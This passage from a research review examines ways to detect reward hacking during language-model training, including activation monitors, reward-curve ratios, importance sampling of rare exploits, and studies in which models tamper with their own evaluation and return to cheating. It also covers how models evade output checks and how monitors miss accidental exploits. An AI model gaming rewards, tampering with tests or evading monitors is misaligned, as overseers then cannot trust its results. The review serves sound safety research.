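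Some evidence supports using internal signals when the text is unclear. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that activations could often reveal hacking while the output still looked harmless or ambiguous, and recommends using them alongside output checks. This warning comes before the model finishes an answer, but not necessarily any earlier in training.

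The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues for internal measures on different grounds, because models can learn to evade checks on their outputs. It lists the cluster separation index as an early indicator, although the index's developers could not measure its lead time. Evasion is mainly a risk when the result of a check feeds into the reward, since a model has no direct incentive to defeat a check that isn't used in training.

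### Training and held-out reward

Another inexpensive check compares two reward curves. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, model the reward as approaching a plateau, and compare how fast the training and held-out rewards get there:

coupling ratio = held-out rate of approach / training rate of approach

If the training reward closes 2 per cent of its remaining distance at each step and the held-out reward closes 1 per cent, the ratio of the held-out rate to the training rate is 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues treat a ratio near 1 as healthy and a ratio falling towards 0 as a sign of hacking.

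They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on school math problems, sampling either 4 or 16 answers per problem. With 4 answers, the ratio stayed below 1 throughout training for two of the models. For the smallest model, with 16 answers, the ratio stayed near 1 for most of its run.

None of these runs had a planted loophole, so nothing confirms that the low ratios came from hacking. Both curves also used the same kind of reward, so a gap between them could just be overfitting, where the model learns its training problems better than new ones. A loophole that works equally well on held-out problems would raise both curves together and leave the ratio at 1. The comparison can detect hacking only if the held-out score doesn't reward the loophole.

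Timing is also a problem, because the formula needs the height of the plateau, which Ghosh and colleagues fitted to the recorded curves. They measured the held-out reward only every 100 steps and used two random seeds. Late in training, the ratio becomes meaningless because the training rate in its denominator approaches zero.

### Estimating exploits that are still rare

Counting cheating answers works poorly when almost none of them cheat. In April 2026 the research group EleutherAI tried to estimate such low rates with importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers trained a copy of a 20-billion-parameter model to exploit flawed graders, had the copy write reasoning, and let the original model continue from the first few words. Each continuation that exploited the flaw counted with the weight

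weight = probability of those words under the original model / probability under the copy

If the original model would write an opening once in 10,000 attempts and the copy would write it once in 10, the weight is 0.001. If 40 per cent of the continuations exploit the flaw, the estimated rate of exploitation is 0.04 per cent. The table compares the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling.

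| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate is too low by a factor of about 100,000, and the last is impossible as a rate. The early errors arose because the openings steer the model towards deliberate cheating, while 62.5 per cent of the exploits at checkpoint 15 followed reasoning that didn't mention cheating. By checkpoint 44 that share had fallen to 17 per cent. A monitor that looks for an intention to cheat could also miss these early, accidental exploits.

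The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. From the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated 6 cases where an exploit later became common from 10 where it did not. But most of those 10 came from models trained on unrelated data, and only two from the model trained to exploit. EleutherAI considers the task too easy, and the experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The published comparison of predictors also omits the trend in the measured exploit rate, which was already rising at the early checkpoints. For four exploit types, however, ordinary sampling found nothing until checkpoint 25, so an earlier estimate above zero could help.

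### Recipes, repeated runs and rebounds

A model that rarely hacks before training can still find a loophole and adopt it quickly. In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues found that such a model could reach onset, the step where half of the answers cheat, much sooner than a model that hacked more often at first. For the same starting model, onset also varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem. Four problem orders chosen with the help of the paper's simulator delayed onset by 97 per cent on average compared with four standard orders.

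An alarm based on the starting model alone, whether it uses complexity or a count of hacks, would therefore miss much of what determines the onset. The simulator uses the whole recipe, but its average error of 11 per cent makes it look slightly more accurate than it is. For one of the eight test recipes, both the simulator and the estimate from five real runs have an error of exactly zero. This would happen if the recipe's runs never reached the threshold, because such runs are assigned the last training step as their onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 13 per cent, still well below the 27 per cent for the estimate from real runs.

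In some runs, reward hacking has more than one onset. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and allowed them to tamper with their own evaluation. In the first ten steps, many answers were attempts to cheat, but most of these attempts failed. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to cheating and succeeded. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

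Whether and how soon hacking returned depended on how much reward the model earned by solving problems honestly. The 4-billion-parameter model kept solving the easier problems and never went back to hacking, but the smaller model solved fewer of them and did go back. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, hacking returned sooner at lower limits.

In such a run, whether an alarm is early depends on how a hack is defined. Deng and colleagues count some failed attempts as hacks, but the PRIME study counts only answers that pass the proxy and fail the gold tests. An alarm at step 15 could come more than ten steps after the first attempts, yet ten steps before successful hacking. A team that stopped monitoring during the honest period would miss the return of hacking.

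Wu and Tang also tracked an internal signal, a direction in the activations derived from pairs of everyday sentences about taking or avoiding illegitimate shortcuts. The signal stayed flat in control runs where tampering was impossible, and it separated hacked from other answers with a score of 0.97, which is good evidence that it is specific to hacking. But it rose along with the hacking rate, and the cheating in these experiments was unambiguous in the output, so counting hacked answers would have given the same warning.

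### A fair comparison

To find out whether a complexity measure adds anything, researchers would need to test it against these alternatives on the same training runs:

1. Train repeated runs with a loophole, and healthy controls in which the loophole is closed. The controls should include runs in which the model improves a great deal, since an alarm that detects any large change would otherwise look accurate.
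2. Compute every signal at the same checkpoints, including the complexity measure, the share of cheating answers, a log-reading agent that sees only past steps, and the step number alone.
3. Set each alarm's threshold on one group of healthy runs, so that all the alarms go off in the same share of them, for example 5 per cent.
4. Freeze the rules and apply them to new runs. Report missed failures, false alarms and lead times under several definitions of onset, and treat hacking that recedes and returns as separate episodes.
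5. Include failures that output checks miss and that only a hidden gold score can confirm.

Hidden failures matter in this comparison because sampling answers is hard to improve on when a direct check can detect the failures. If 1 per cent of answers involve cheating and the check can detect it, a sample of 300 answers will include at least one such case about 95 per cent of the time. The complexity measure should also get no more computation than the direct checks, since the extra computation could be used to check more answers.

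Measuring an alarm's false-alarm rate requires many healthy runs, which is a practical obstacle but not a prohibitive one. Even if the alarm never goes off falsely, it takes 59 healthy runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent. The smaller *SimHack* model took about 13 GPU-hours per run, so 59 runs would take nearly 800 GPU-hours. The 325 runs in the *SimHack* dataset already include the answers, rewards and hacking labels needed to test output checks, but testing a complexity measure would also require the saved weights.

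No published study appears to have made this comparison for a complexity measure. The tests of TRACE came closest. They included clean runs and hacks that a text monitor missed, but they did not compare lead times at equal false alarm rates.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a hacking run with a clean one. For each weight matrix, it finds the strongest direction of change from the starting weights and compares that direction at steps 20 and 80. On a scale where 1 means the direction did not turn, the clean run averaged about 0.8 and the hacking run about 0.2 lower. But the hacking run's proxy reward had already levelled off by about step 50, so a measurement that needs step 80 comes too late to warn of the hacking. The direction can also turn without any change in effective rank, so the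 comparison measures drift rather than complexity.
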